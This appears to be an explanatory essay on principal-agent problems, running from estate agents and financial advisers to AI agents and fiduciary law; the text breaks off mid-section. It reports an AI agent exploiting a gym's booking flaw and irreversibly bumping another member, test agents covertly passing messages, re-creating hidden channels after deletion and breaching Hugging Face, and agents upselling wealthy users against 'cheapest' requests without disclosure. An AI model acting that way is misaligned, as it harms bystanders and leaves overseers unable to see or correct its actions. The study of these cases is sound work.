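# How to tell whether an intermediary still serves the goals of the party it acts for

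## What it means for an intermediary to take over a principal's goals

An intermediary is a person, organisation or piece of software that acts, chooses or filters on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Delegation is the act of handing the task to the intermediary. Intermediaries include brokers, fund managers, elected officials, regulators, online platforms, the algorithms that pick what appears in a news feed, and AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Economists, lawyers, political scientists and AI researchers have all asked how a principal can tell whether an intermediary still serves the principal's goals, and they disagree about which sign is decisive.

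### Why delegation always leaves room for choice

A traveller asks an assistant to book a trip. She says she needs to be in Lisbon by Tuesday evening, staying somewhere near the conference that isn't extravagant, and leaves the rest to the assistant. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the usual reasons why delegating is worthwhile: the person who takes on the task may be better at it, may know more, or may have time that costs less. They add that delegating only helps if the assistant has some freedom of action, a point economic theory tends to overlook. If the traveller dictated every click, she would save nothing. But that freedom also means the trip can go wrong when the two of them want different things.

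Careful instructions narrow the assistant's freedom to choose but never remove it. The assistant sees forty fares but sends the traveller only one, a gap economists call hidden information. She also cannot see whether the assistant compared prices for an hour or took the top result, which they call hidden action. Even ten pages of instructions would be incomplete, because she cannot foresee an airport strike or a cheap flight that lands at two in the morning. The assistant may also have other principals, such as her employer, which pays for the trip and has a travel policy, and two colleagues who share the assistant. When their wishes conflict, the assistant has to choose, and can defend almost any choice to one of them by pointing to what another wanted.

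The agency cost is the traveller's loss from delegating: the difference between the trip she gets and the one she would have wanted the assistant to choose, plus the time she spends checking. Nearly every delegation has some agency cost, so finding one does little to show that she has lost control of her travel. For example, she still has control if she just pays twenty euros too much for a flight.

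### A working definition

A takeover of goals is a state in which goals other than the principal's own govern what the intermediary does, and in which the principal can no longer correct it. Both halves matter. Suppose the assistant can collect hotel points on a private account. That is a conflict of interest, a position in which the intermediary gains from choices that are worse for the principal. If the assistant gives in to it, but the traveller can see the alternatives and say "not that hotel again", she has a disloyal assistant and a remedy. It becomes a takeover when the points decide the bookings and she either has no way of noticing or notices and can do nothing about it. (How much influence amounts to "governing" is a matter of degree, and there is no obvious threshold.)

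The hotel points example is a case of substituted goals. The traveller still wants a quiet room near the venue at a fair price, but the assistant pursues something else while acting for her.

When an assistant implants a goal, the traveller's own wishes change. For example, an assistant might show her only one hotel chain for years and praise its gold status until she plans her trips around keeping it. The assistant then follows her instructions exactly and she is satisfied, but it produced the wish behind them. This is harder to detect because what she gets matches what she asks for. It is also harder to define. An assistant who turned her into a railway enthusiast by once suggesting the night train also produced a goal in her, and few people would call that a takeover. People still disagree about what makes a goal the principal's "own" when someone else helped produce it.

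Applying the definition requires first identifying the principal. Korinek and Balwit imagine a developer, Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, finds out that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. In their terms, the system has direct alignment, because it pursues its operator's goals, but lacks social alignment, which concerns the goals of everyone it affects. A reader who relies on that feed to choose her news might regard herself as the principal and judge the same system much more harshly.

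The roles divide further with AI agents. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistants, distinguishes three roles: the owner, who keeps an agent running and can shut it down; the principal, on whose behalf it acts; and the delegator, who assigns it a particular task. One person often fills all three. But when a vendor owns the agent and a customer is the principal, the agent can serve the vendor well while failing the customer.

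### What resembles a takeover

Error is the most common thing mistaken for a takeover of the principal's goals. Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three steps at which goals can get lost: the principal works out what she wants, she conveys it, and the intermediary acts on it. In their example, Ted wants to screen job applications without racial bias, so he builds a program and leaves race out of its training data. The program still makes biased decisions because it uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. This is the opposite of what Ted wanted, but no rival goal caused it, and he can try to fix it once he finds out.

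Shirking is closer to substitution. An assistant who takes the first acceptable fare in order to go home early has a competing goal, but that goal only reduces the effort spent on the traveller's trip, without redirecting it elsewhere. Shirking would become substitution if the assistant began steering the traveller towards conferences that are easy to book and she had no way of finding out.

An intermediary can also depart from the principal's choices through legitimate discretion. For example, an assistant may pick a later flight than the traveller would have picked because the early one is often delayed. The traveller has an assistant for this kind of judgment, and an intermediary whose choices always matched the principal's would add little beyond saved time. To tell whether such a choice is legitimate, it helps to know whether the assistant would explain it and change it on request.

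The last case is overreach in the means, where the intermediary pursues the principal's goal by a method the principal never authorised. A small incident in an Australian gym in 2026 has become the standard example.

### The gym waiting list

In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Andrew Bird describes building a bot to book popular gym classes that filled up too fast. The bot ran on Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. While trying to book, it found that the gym's booking software didn't check what each user was allowed to do. As a result, the bot could reserve classes months before booking opened and cancel other members' reservations.

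According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, Bird asked whether the agent could move him up a waiting list. The agent tested the flaw on the person in first place, which removed them from the list, and told Bird that he had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to put the person back, it said it could not. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the event to 30 April 2026, but most people heard of it only when ABC News reported it on 10 August.

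The story rests largely on Bird's own account, and Information Age reports that many readers doubted it because Bird works for a company that sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, still treated it as a genuine warning. In a notice the day after the broadcast, ASD (2026) classed it as specification gaming, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

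On the definition above, this was not a takeover, because the agent was pursuing only Bird's goal of getting a place in the class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a series of recent AI breaches in the same way, with humans defining the objective and agents improvising the means. Bird could also still direct his agent. He objected, and when he later told it to write to the software provider about the flaw, it did. He couldn't reverse one act, which left the stranger at the head of the queue worse off, but an irreversible act does not mean that the principal has lost control of the agent.

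The agent violated a limit that Bird cared about, but it had no other purpose to put in place of Bird's, so the distinction between means and ends still holds. One might object that Bird surely also had the goal of not cheating other gym members. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* attributes the trouble to unwritten rules of this sort, which any human would take as part of the request. If all such unwritten wishes count among a principal's goals, the agent did act against Bird's goals, and the distinction becomes less clear.

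Overreach can become more serious when the improvised means get in the way of correction. Axios also reports that AI agents OpenAI was testing found they could leave messages for later agents inside the company's systems, and used this to swap credentials and ways of breaking in. While dealing with a server outage, researchers unwittingly deleted these messages, which they hadn't noticed. It took the agents no more than two days to start exchanging messages by a different route, and they eventually broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Their objective had still come from humans, so it is doubtful that they were pursuing a foreign goal. But OpenAI's staff could hardly correct conduct they didn't know about, and to that extent the second half of the definition applied.

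### Five questions to ask of any intermediary

Five questions bring out most of what people disagree about.

- Who sets the goals? This covers both whether the intermediary's aims began with the principal and whether the principal's present aims began with the intermediary. It is central for those who hold that what matters is where the goals came from.
- Who holds the decision rights? The person with the recognised right to decide (formal authority) may not be the one who effectively controls the decision (real authority), and for those who hold that what matters is who decides in fact, only the latter counts.
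- Can the principal dissent? She has to be able to learn what the intermediary did, object to it, and have the objection change something, and on the view that what matters is whether the principal can object, this is the test.
- What competence does the principal retain? Could the traveller still judge a fare, or book one herself? This too weighs most with those who look at who decides in fact, since a right to decide is worth little to someone who must take every recommendation on trust.
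- Can the principal remove the intermediary, and at what switching cost, meaning what must she give up to replace or drop it? Those who rely on the power to object need a good answer here, because the possibility of dismissal gives an objection its force.

Removing an AI agent can be complicated because, as Ferreira points out, revoking its mandate ends its authority to act for the principal, while shutting it down ends its operation, and different parties may hold the two powers. There are also milder controls. The Indian Express, writing about the gym case, cites a Wharton business school guide that lists the ability to edit, pause, stop or reverse what an agent does. Bird could stop his agent, but the person at the head of the queue needed him to be able to reverse what it had done.

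Two further views apply across all five questions. One judges an intermediary by results, and the other by undivided loyalty to the principal. On the first view, an assistant served the traveller well if she had a good trip, and she might well have had one even if she could neither question nor dismiss the assistant. On the second, the assistant served her well by choosing for her sake, even if the hotel turned out to be terrible.

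### The worry before AI

The sociologist Robert Michels described much of this in 1911, in a study of socialist parties and trade unions. The extracts from Michels in *Oligarchy* begin with intermediaries whom members controlled closely. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes, and a negotiator needed a written authority signed by every member. The accounts were open to all, partly so that any member could learn enough to take over the leadership. As the organisations grew, the work came to require legal knowledge, oratory and full-time staff. Committees met in private, and members received only summary reports. Members could still dismiss their leaders but seldom dared to, because nobody else could do the job. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian chamber resigned after the rank and file disagreed with them over a general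 strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

Michels describes a possible case of implanted goals. In 1905, miners in the Ruhr went on strike against the wishes of their union leaders, and most observers thought the strike was spontaneous. According to Michels, the leaders had spent months stirring the miners up with threats of a strike, so the miners believed they had their leaders' approval. He may be right, but the miners may also have had enough reasons of their own to strike.

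Michels called the drift towards rule by a few a law, but his evidence is too weak to support that claim. He mostly gives examples from parties he knew, and he sometimes relies on a supposed German instinct for discipline. He also conceded that a party that needs leaders can still replace them, and that leaders who fear rivals have to stay in touch with the members. John D. May goes further in *Democracy, Organization, Michels*, reading him as giving a favourable account of how organisation and democracy fit together.

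According to the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, the leaders of the German Social Democrats came to treat the party as an end in itself rather than a means to revolution. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described a similar change in public offices. He argued that officials drilled in following rules may come to treat following them as the goal, and he called this the displacement of goals. One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The US Department of Labor ruled that Balchen could not become a citizen because his time on Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica had interrupted the required five years of residence. Goal displacement can happen without anyone gaining from it, unlike capture, which is the lasting diversion of a body such as a regulator towards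 another party's interest.

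## The view that results decide

Economists usually judge an intermediary by what the principal ends up with. On this view, an intermediary serves the principal to the extent that outcomes match what the principal would have chosen with the same information. An estate agent who cares only about her commission still serves her client if she gets the price the client would have held out for.

One reason to look at results is that everyone who acts for others has interests of their own, so almost everyone would fail a test of pure motives. Another is that motives are hard to observe, while prices and fees are recorded. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) set out what became the standard economic account of delegation, which assumes that both sides look after themselves. It begins with Adam Smith's doubt that directors who manage other people's money will watch it as anxiously as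 partners watch their own. The paper deals with managers and shareholders, but Jensen and Meckling point out that the same problem exists in universities, government bureaus, unions and the property market.

### Agency cost and a worked example

Jensen and Meckling divide agency cost into three parts:

- monitoring costs, which are what the principal spends on watching and controlling the intermediary
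- bonding costs, which are what the intermediary spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, or on making sure the principal gets compensation for bad behaviour
- the residual loss, which is the money value of what the principal still loses because the intermediary's decisions differ from the best ones for her.

Suppose Anna is selling a flat and has an offer of €300,000. Her estate agent knows the market and expects €310,000 if the flat stays on sale for another month. That month would cost Anna €1,000 in interest and bills, so if she knew what the agent knows, she would wait and be €9,000 better off. The agent earns 1.5% of the price, so waiting would bring the agent €150 more for an extra month of viewings. The agent therefore advises Anna to take the offer. If she does, the residual loss is €9,000 (ignoring the small difference in commission). Nobody has spent anything on checking, so the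 agency cost is also €9,000.

Now suppose Anna pays €400 for an independent valuation, and the agent pays €100 for insurance that would compensate her for misleading advice. Because of the valuation, Anna holds out for two weeks, which costs her €500, and she sells for €306,000. That leaves her with €305,500 instead of the €309,000 she would have had after the full month. The residual loss is now €3,500, and the agency cost is 400 + 100 + 3,500 = €4,000.

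Anna might stop there, because a second valuation could easily cost more than it recovers. Economists worry more about a large, recurring loss that extra checking could have prevented at a lower cost.

Only the agent knew about the €310,000, though. Anna saw an offer, some advice and a sale, and she could not have known from these that she had lost €9,000.

### Three comparisons

Nobody can observe what a fully informed principal would have chosen, so economists use substitutes. They can compare what the intermediary does for the principal with what it does on its own account, when it keeps all the gains. They can also compare how it treats two clients who make the same request. Finally, they can compare the result with the instruction itself, if the instruction was clear enough to show whether the intermediary followed it.

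All of these tests assume something about goals. Comparing what the intermediary does for itself with what it does for a client assumes that the two want roughly the same thing. Comparing two clients assumes that people who ask for the same thing want the same thing, and checking the intermediary's actions against the instruction assumes that the client meant what she said.

### Estate agents who sell their own homes

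The best-known own-account comparison is by Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*. They reasoned that estate agents have an incentive to talk clients into selling too cheaply and too quickly, for the same reason as Anna's agent, and that this incentive disappears when agents sell their own homes. They compared homes that agents owned with homes that agents sold for clients, using records from a multiple listing service, the shared database in which American agents advertise properties. After controlling for observable features of the houses, they found that the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more, or about €11,000 on a €300,000 house, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

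Another possible explanation is that agents own nicer houses. Levitt and Syverson raised this possibility and controlled for 61 words and phrases from the listings. They also found larger differences where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients, which fits their theory better than this alternative. The longer wait also fits their theory better, since there is no obvious reason for a nicer house to sell more slowly.

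Sixty-one phrases may still have been too few. In *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018) used a statistical method to select words from the written remarks in Atlanta and Phoenix listings. They kept about 600 words for each city that helped predict either the price or whether an agent owned the house. Before they accounted for these words, agents' homes appeared to sell for 3 to 4% more, much as in the earlier work. After they did, the premium fell to 1.7% in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta. Many of the words typical of agents' homes described cheap improvements, such as new paint or new appliances.

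Liu and colleagues take this to suggest that agents don't exploit their clients, which goes a little further than the Phoenix figure supports. Their method also compares repainted houses owned by agents with repainted houses owned by clients. That makes sense for finding out whether agents hold out for a higher price when the house is theirs. But if an agent repaints her own house before selling it and never suggests this to clients, she is failing them in a way the estimate excludes. Perhaps clients hear the advice and ignore it, but listings don't show whether they do.

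Lopez (2019), in *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions*, used data on sellers as well as houses and found that sellers with an estate agent's licence got about 1.6% more, or $3,200, as did the spouses, siblings and parents of licence holders. Both groups seemed to use inside knowledge to time the market. This suggests that information is worth money to a seller, but it doesn't show that agents withhold it from clients, many of whom couldn't time the market anyway because they have to move on a particular date.

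So the difference is probably smaller than 3.7%, and in some cities there may be none. Even 1.6% of a house's price is a noticeable sum, but losing it is an ordinary agency cost, far short of the agent replacing the client's goals with their own.

### AI agents that guess what the user can afford

The own-account comparison is hard to apply to AI agents, because they don't normally buy flights or sell houses for themselves. But researchers can easily give one AI agent the same request from many different clients, which would be very difficult with a human broker.

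Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, did this about 325,000 times with 13 AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. The agents had to recommend flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans in Colorado, or doctoral programmes in computer science. Every user had the same 200 options in each domain, at the same prices. Flight prices ranged from $91 to $883.

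The users were 32 invented people, all called Alex, who covered every combination of two possible values for finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Sixteen were wealthy and sixteen were in financial trouble, and each wealthy Alex had a poorer counterpart with the same values on the other four attributes. In the main condition, the agent could choose to look up any of this information with a tool. Nobody told it to consider the user's wealth, but most of the models looked up the user's finances in more than 90% of trials.

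Every agent had to return five recommendations. The researchers took the average price of the five and calculated what they call the discrimination gap:

Δ = E[*p*(*r*) | wealthy] − E[*p*(*r*) | poorer]

Here *r* is the set of recommendations, *p*(*r*) is their average price, and E is the average over the personas in each group. If wealthy users got flights costing $400 on average and poorer users got flights costing $250, the gap would be $150. An agent that ignored wealth would have a gap of about zero.

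Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain where they gave enough valid answers. The table shows the gaps Priyanshu and colleagues found for six of the models, averaged over requests that differed in what the user said about price and quality.

| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month | PhD programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
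| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | too few valid answers |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Information about wealth seems to cause the gap. When the researchers blocked access to only the user's finances, the flight gap fell to between −$11 and $17 for all 13 models. Blocking information about the user's job instead left most of the gap in place and sometimes widened it. For GPT-5.5, the insurance gap rose from $122 to $171.

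The agents could also infer wealth from emails unrelated to the task. Each persona had an inbox of ten messages, with the same subject lines in the wealthy and poorer versions. Under the subject "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, one version mentioned capital gains of $847,000 and the other a salary of $31,400. Agents that could see only the subject lines showed no significant gap. When agents could read the whole inbox, the flight gap was on average about a third as large as for agents with access to the profile. When Claude Opus 4.8 could read only two emails, its gap was $248, larger than with the full profile. The researchers suspect that agents limited to a few messages choose the financial ones and read little else that would weaken their effect.

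### Does a price gap mean that anyone is worse off?

A gap between two groups could mean that the agent pushes expensive options on the wealthy, that it finds bargains for the poor, or both. To find out which, the researchers ran trials in which the agent knew nothing about the user. Information about the user raised the average price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poorer ones, compared with this baseline. For insurance, it raised the price by $172 a month for wealthy users and lowered it by only $14 for poorer ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

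Priyanshu and colleagues see this as upselling, since wealthy users account for most of the movement in recommendations. To check whether a few very expensive options were responsible, they repeated the calculation using each option's price rank, and the imbalance grew. With doctoral programmes, however, recommendations moved more for poorer users. The check also doesn't quite exclude a more innocent explanation. If an agent already leans towards cheap options when it knows nothing about the user, it has little room to go lower for poor users and plenty of room to go higher for wealthy ones.

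Either way, Priyanshu and colleagues say that the gap alone doesn't show harm. A wealthy traveller who just asks for a flight may be glad to be offered a direct one with a better seat, and a traveller who is short of money may be glad that the agent didn't suggest it. A good human travel agent would probably make similar guesses. The study measured the prices of recommendations and had no real users to say whether they liked them.

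Things are different when the user has said what she wants, as in some trials where she asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights that cost $336 on average to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, although both groups had made the same request and the list of available flights was the same. Since each answer contained five flights, even a perfect agent would have averaged more than the $91 of the cheapest ticket. But it would have given everyone the same five, because which flights are cheapest doesn't depend on the traveller's wealth. Priyanshu and colleagues therefore treat these trials as clear evidence that an agent has acted against its user, whether or not she would have enjoyed the better seat.

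The result is much weaker for other models. When users asked for the cheapest flight, the gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, even though Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest overall flight gap, at $198. Most of that $198 must therefore come from requests that left the model more freedom, so it more plausibly reflects guesses about the user's tastes than disregard for instructions.

It is also unclear what goal could have replaced the user's in the Gemini 2.5 Flash case. No airline was paying the agent, and the researchers don't assume that the models have intentions. They suggest that the agent may interpret "cheapest" relative to what it infers the user can comfortably afford. If so, the case is closer to Ted's biased hiring program, which involved an error in interpreting the task rather than a rival interest.

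A takeover also requires that the principal can no longer correct the intermediary, and most of these users still could. When they set a maximum price in dollars, the gap fell nearly to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a user has to know that she needs to set a limit, and the agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. In most cases they recommended the more expensive flight without saying that a cheaper one existed.

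### The principal's goals have to be known first

To judge whether a result is bad for the principal, one has to know what she wanted. The estate agent studies assume that clients want the highest price, perhaps with some allowance for the time it takes. *Who Is “Misleading” Whom in Real Estate Transactions?*, a study of listings in Indiana, found that the homes that sold faster and for less than agents' own were mainly those of institutional clients. These institutions were keen to sell and willing to accept a lower price in return for speed, so an agent who got them a quick sale at a lower price may have done just what they wanted. Their hurry can't explain everything, since the differences came mostly from agents with little or moderate experience, and an institution's hurry doesn't depend on which agent it hires. But anyone who looked only at the price would have blamed the agents for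 the whole difference.

The right standard is also somewhat unsettled. Jensen and Meckling measure the loss against the decisions that would be best for the principal's welfare, which may differ from those she would make with full information. An investor might understand that index funds tend to do better and still want to put her savings into gold. A broker who buys the gold has followed her choice but quite possibly lowered her welfare. Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that informed people choose what is best for them.

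Results are an even less reliable test if the intermediary helped to form the goals, because the standard then shifts with the conduct it is supposed to measure. A news feed that has led a reader to want outrage will score very well at giving her what she wants.

### Bad luck and poor skill

A single bad result is weak evidence against an intermediary. A house may sell badly because the only serious buyer lost his job that week, and an honest broker can recommend a fund just before it crashes. Economists respond by repeating the comparison, because luck tends to cancel out over many cases, leaving any real difference.

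Suppose the prices of similar houses vary with a standard deviation of 10%. In a single sale, nobody could tell a shortfall of 3.7% from ordinary variation. Over 400 sales, the standard error of the average is 10% divided by the square root of 400, or 0.5%, so the same average shortfall would stand out. Priyanshu and colleagues applied a similar idea to 16 pairs of personas. If wealth made no difference, the wealthier Alex in each pair would be as likely to get the cheaper recommendations as the more expensive ones. The researchers could therefore check all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways of reversing the differences to see how rarely chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one they found.

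This works well for researchers and regulators but helps Anna much less. People buy or sell a home about once every ten years, so she will never have 400 sales to average. She can learn that estate agents tend to undersell by a percent or two, but not whether her own agent did.

Repeated bad results don't rule out poor skill either, because an incompetent intermediary keeps getting them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees in four parallel runs of the same market. In two of the runs, chance decided whether an employee got Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. When the same item sold in both of these runs, once through each model, the stronger model got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when the stronger model sold it and $38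 when the weaker one did. The employees with weaker agents lost money consistently because those agents were worse at haggling, and there is no sign that the agents were pursuing anything other than their users' goals. The employees didn't notice the difference, and without the parallel runs they would have had nothing to compare their deals with.

The own-account comparison is most useful for separating poor skill from a rival goal, because it shows whether the intermediary does better when it has a reason to. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, studied more than 4,000 Canadian financial advisers and almost 500,000 of their clients between 1999 and 2013. The clients traded too often, bought funds that had recently done well and paid high fees, and after costs they did about 3% a year worse than a passive benchmark. The advisers did the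 same with their own money, which is hard to explain as a conflict of interest, even though many advisers earn commissions on the funds they sell. The advisers paid similar annual fees (2.43%, compared with 2.36% for clients) and earned similarly poor returns.

Linnainmaa and colleagues examined whether advisers held bad funds to sell them more convincingly. They compared how advisers invested before, during and after their time in the industry and found no systematic change, so most apparently believed their own advice. Judged by results alone, these advisers served their clients badly, but banning commissions wouldn't help much if they would recommend the same funds anyway.

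An AI agent's treatment of other clients can also show whether a poor result came from lack of ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash found cheap flights for poorer users, so lack of ability can't explain why wealthy users with the same request got flights that cost $208 more.

Even comparing an adviser's own portfolio with her clients' can miss a conflict of interest at the firm. Linnainmaa and colleagues note that a firm could profit from expensive funds by hiring advisers who sincerely believe in them. Such an adviser's own portfolio would look just like her clients'. They doubt that this happened in their sample, where the advisers were franchisees whom the firms hardly screened. No comparison of results would catch an estate agent who took a secret payment from the buyer but still got the seller the best possible price.

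## The view that undivided loyalty decides

A court would easily decide the case of that estate agent. Under American agency law, someone who acts for another may not keep a secret commission, so the seller could make her hand over the buyer's payment even though the sale cost him nothing.

Lawyers call such an intermediary a fiduciary, meaning someone who has discretion over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. The fiduciary view, which many writers on business ethics share, judges an intermediary by whose benefit it uses this discretion for. An unresolved conflict of interest is therefore a breach even if no harm follows. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because she had a personal stake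 in the decision.

### Why courts judge position rather than outcome

One reason for this view is that when a trustee has a stake in a venture, neither she nor anyone else can tell how much it influenced her, even if she honestly thinks the venture is a good one. In a single case, a conflict of interest is also easier to establish than a bad result. Anna can't tell from one sale whether her agent undersold her flat, but she might find out that the agent took money from the buyer.

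Another reason is that instructions can't cover everything an agent might do. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a client who sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the client for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The client got what he asked for at the price he named, and he probably never thought to forbid this, but a general duty of loyalty forbids it anyway. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of American agency law, presents the duty as a way to spare principals from listing everything an agent must not do.

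Principals can also agree to a conflict of interest. An agent may act for both buyer and seller if both know and consent, and Anna knew about the 1.5% commission when she hired her agent. Oddly, this means the commission is no breach even though it may cost sellers a percent or two of the price, while the secret payment is a breach even if it cost the seller nothing. A defender of the fiduciary view could answer that Anna can allow for a commission when she listens to the agent's advice, but not for a payment she has never heard of. That seems right, as long as she understands how commissions affect advice.

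An intermediary with a conflict of interest may still serve the principal's goals. The fiduciary view nevertheless treats the conflict as decisive because the principal usually can't tell whether the intermediary has resisted the temptation to act on it.

### The four duties

Lange groups what a fiduciary owes into four duties, which are easy to illustrate with an estate agent:

- Loyalty requires her to act in the client's interests and not put her own, or anyone else's, first. She breaches it if she steers Anna towards a buyer who has promised her future work.
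- Care requires competent and informed judgment. If she never looks up recent sale prices, she is in breach even if she happens to guess the right price.
- Good faith requires her to use her authority only for purposes that fit the relationship. With a key to the flat for viewings, she may not put up a friend there for the weekend.
- Candour requires her to tell the client what the client needs to know, such as that the person making the offer is the agent's brother.

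Other lists differ a little. The Restatement, for instance, also has duties of confidentiality and obedience.

An intermediary's sincerity doesn't excuse a conflict of interest. The Canadian financial advisers who bought the same poor funds for themselves as for their clients honestly believed in those funds. They arguably failed in their duty of care, but whether they were also disloyal depends on what their clients knew about the commissions and accepted.

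### When the conflict belongs to the developer

A secret commission on an AI agent's purchases would go to the company that runs the agent, since the agent has no bank account. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because the company has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed her instruction, and she may never learn of the cheaper offer.

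Agency law can't simply treat the software as the disloyal party. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, add that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter it. Most proposals therefore put the duties on companies.

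Lange gives the fullest argument for applying this view to AI assistants. A developer decides how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes, and these choices affect users' time, attention, mental health and judgment. Users can't inspect how the assistant was trained or check whom it favours. They also come to rely on it as they tell it more about themselves over months of use.

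Lange concedes that this isn't enough to make the developer a fiduciary, because employers have similar power over employees and aren't their fiduciaries. The developer must also have given an undertaking, which means that it has led users to believe it will act in their interest and they reasonably rely on this. Lange thinks developers give this undertaking through design. An assistant that seems attentive and concerned invites the user to rely on it, and fiduciary law can hold a company to that invitation even if the contract denies it. A companion app or a general assistant that someone has used for months would qualify, but a tool used for a single session probably wouldn't. Lange leaves open how this applies to models that people download and run themselves.

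The weakest step is the claim that an attentive product has undertaken to put its user first. Shop assistants are attentive too, and few customers take this as a promise to put them first. The case is stronger for a product that its maker advertises as the user's own adviser or agent.

The companies promise much less in writing. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None accepted a duty of loyalty, and all put most of the risk of relying on the answers on the user. Greenwood doesn't think this is inevitable, because companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent. Lawyers need that promise to protect their clients' legal privilege, so they can insist on it in a way that ordinary consumers can't.

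In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) also doubt that existing law will impose a duty of loyalty. They argue that American courts are unlikely to find an agency relationship because it requires the principal to control the agent directly. They want Congress to create a duty modeled on agency law, starting with sectors such as health and finance. It would bind both the developer that trained the model and the deployer that offers the agent to users, but only within the task the user has delegated.

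The brief would require companies to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, to get informed consent before using the data for anything beyond the user's instructions, and to get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions. It would also bar them from steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. This rule on steering is milder than Lange's account of loyalty, since it applies only when the harm is material, but the rule on data is as strict as that account. A lawyer who trades shares on what a client told her is in breach even if the client loses nothing, and Genasci Smith and colleagues want the same rule for a shopping agent's operator.

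### Eliminating, neutralising or ceasing

Under fiduciary doctrine, as Lange describes it, a fiduciary who can eliminate a conflict must do so. If she can't, she must neutralise it, which means keeping it from influencing her judgment. If she can't do that either, she must stop the conflicted activity.

Lange's main example is engagement, meaning how much and how often people use an assistant. A developer that earns more when users stay longer has a reason to train an assistant that flatters them. To neutralise this incentive, Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behaviour, and having independent reviewers examine the training. Developers would also record why they made decisions that affect users, and hold identifiable people responsible for those decisions.

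This may not be enough. A financial firm can separate an adviser's commission from her advice, at least in principle. But if a developer trains a model to maximise engagement, the commercial interest shapes the model's judgment directly, and current methods struggle to separate the two. Lange concludes that the activity has to stop where they can't be separated. Presumably that means dropping engagement as a training target, which might leave some companion apps without a viable business.

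Flattery can also arise without any such motive, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Lange treats training on these ratings as a problem of care at first. It becomes a problem of loyalty if the developer knows the ratings are misleading but doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement.

Advertising shows the difference between eliminating a conflict of interest and neutralising it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compiles what companies were saying about advertising in May 2026. Anthropic said that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers, which would eliminate this conflict. OpenAI said that ads in ChatGPT were clearly labelled, appeared below the answer and did not influence it, which would neutralise the conflict if true. Both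 companies still have an interest in keeping their subscribers.

### Testing whether AI agents keep the duties

Researchers have turned some of these duties into tests. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which an AI agent negotiates for a simulated user over things like refunds, medical bills and used goods. There are 252 situations, each with seven versions of the other side's tactics, which makes 1,764 scenarios. The benchmark covers five duties:

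- loyalty, which here means never accepting terms worse than the user's limit
- obedience, which means asking before going beyond the authority the user gave
- confidentiality about the user's limit, weaknesses and sensitive facts
- candour, which means making no false claims
- diligence, such as escalating a complaint when a company stonewalls.

Other negotiation benchmarks often report how many deals an agent closes. This agreement rate measures none of the five duties, because it doesn't depend on the terms of the deal or how the agent reached it. Liu shows this with a simple program that always accepts the first offer. The program reached agreement in every scenario but accepted terms below the user's limit in 99% of them. A faithful agent has to walk away in a tenth of the scenarios, because no acceptable deal exists in them.

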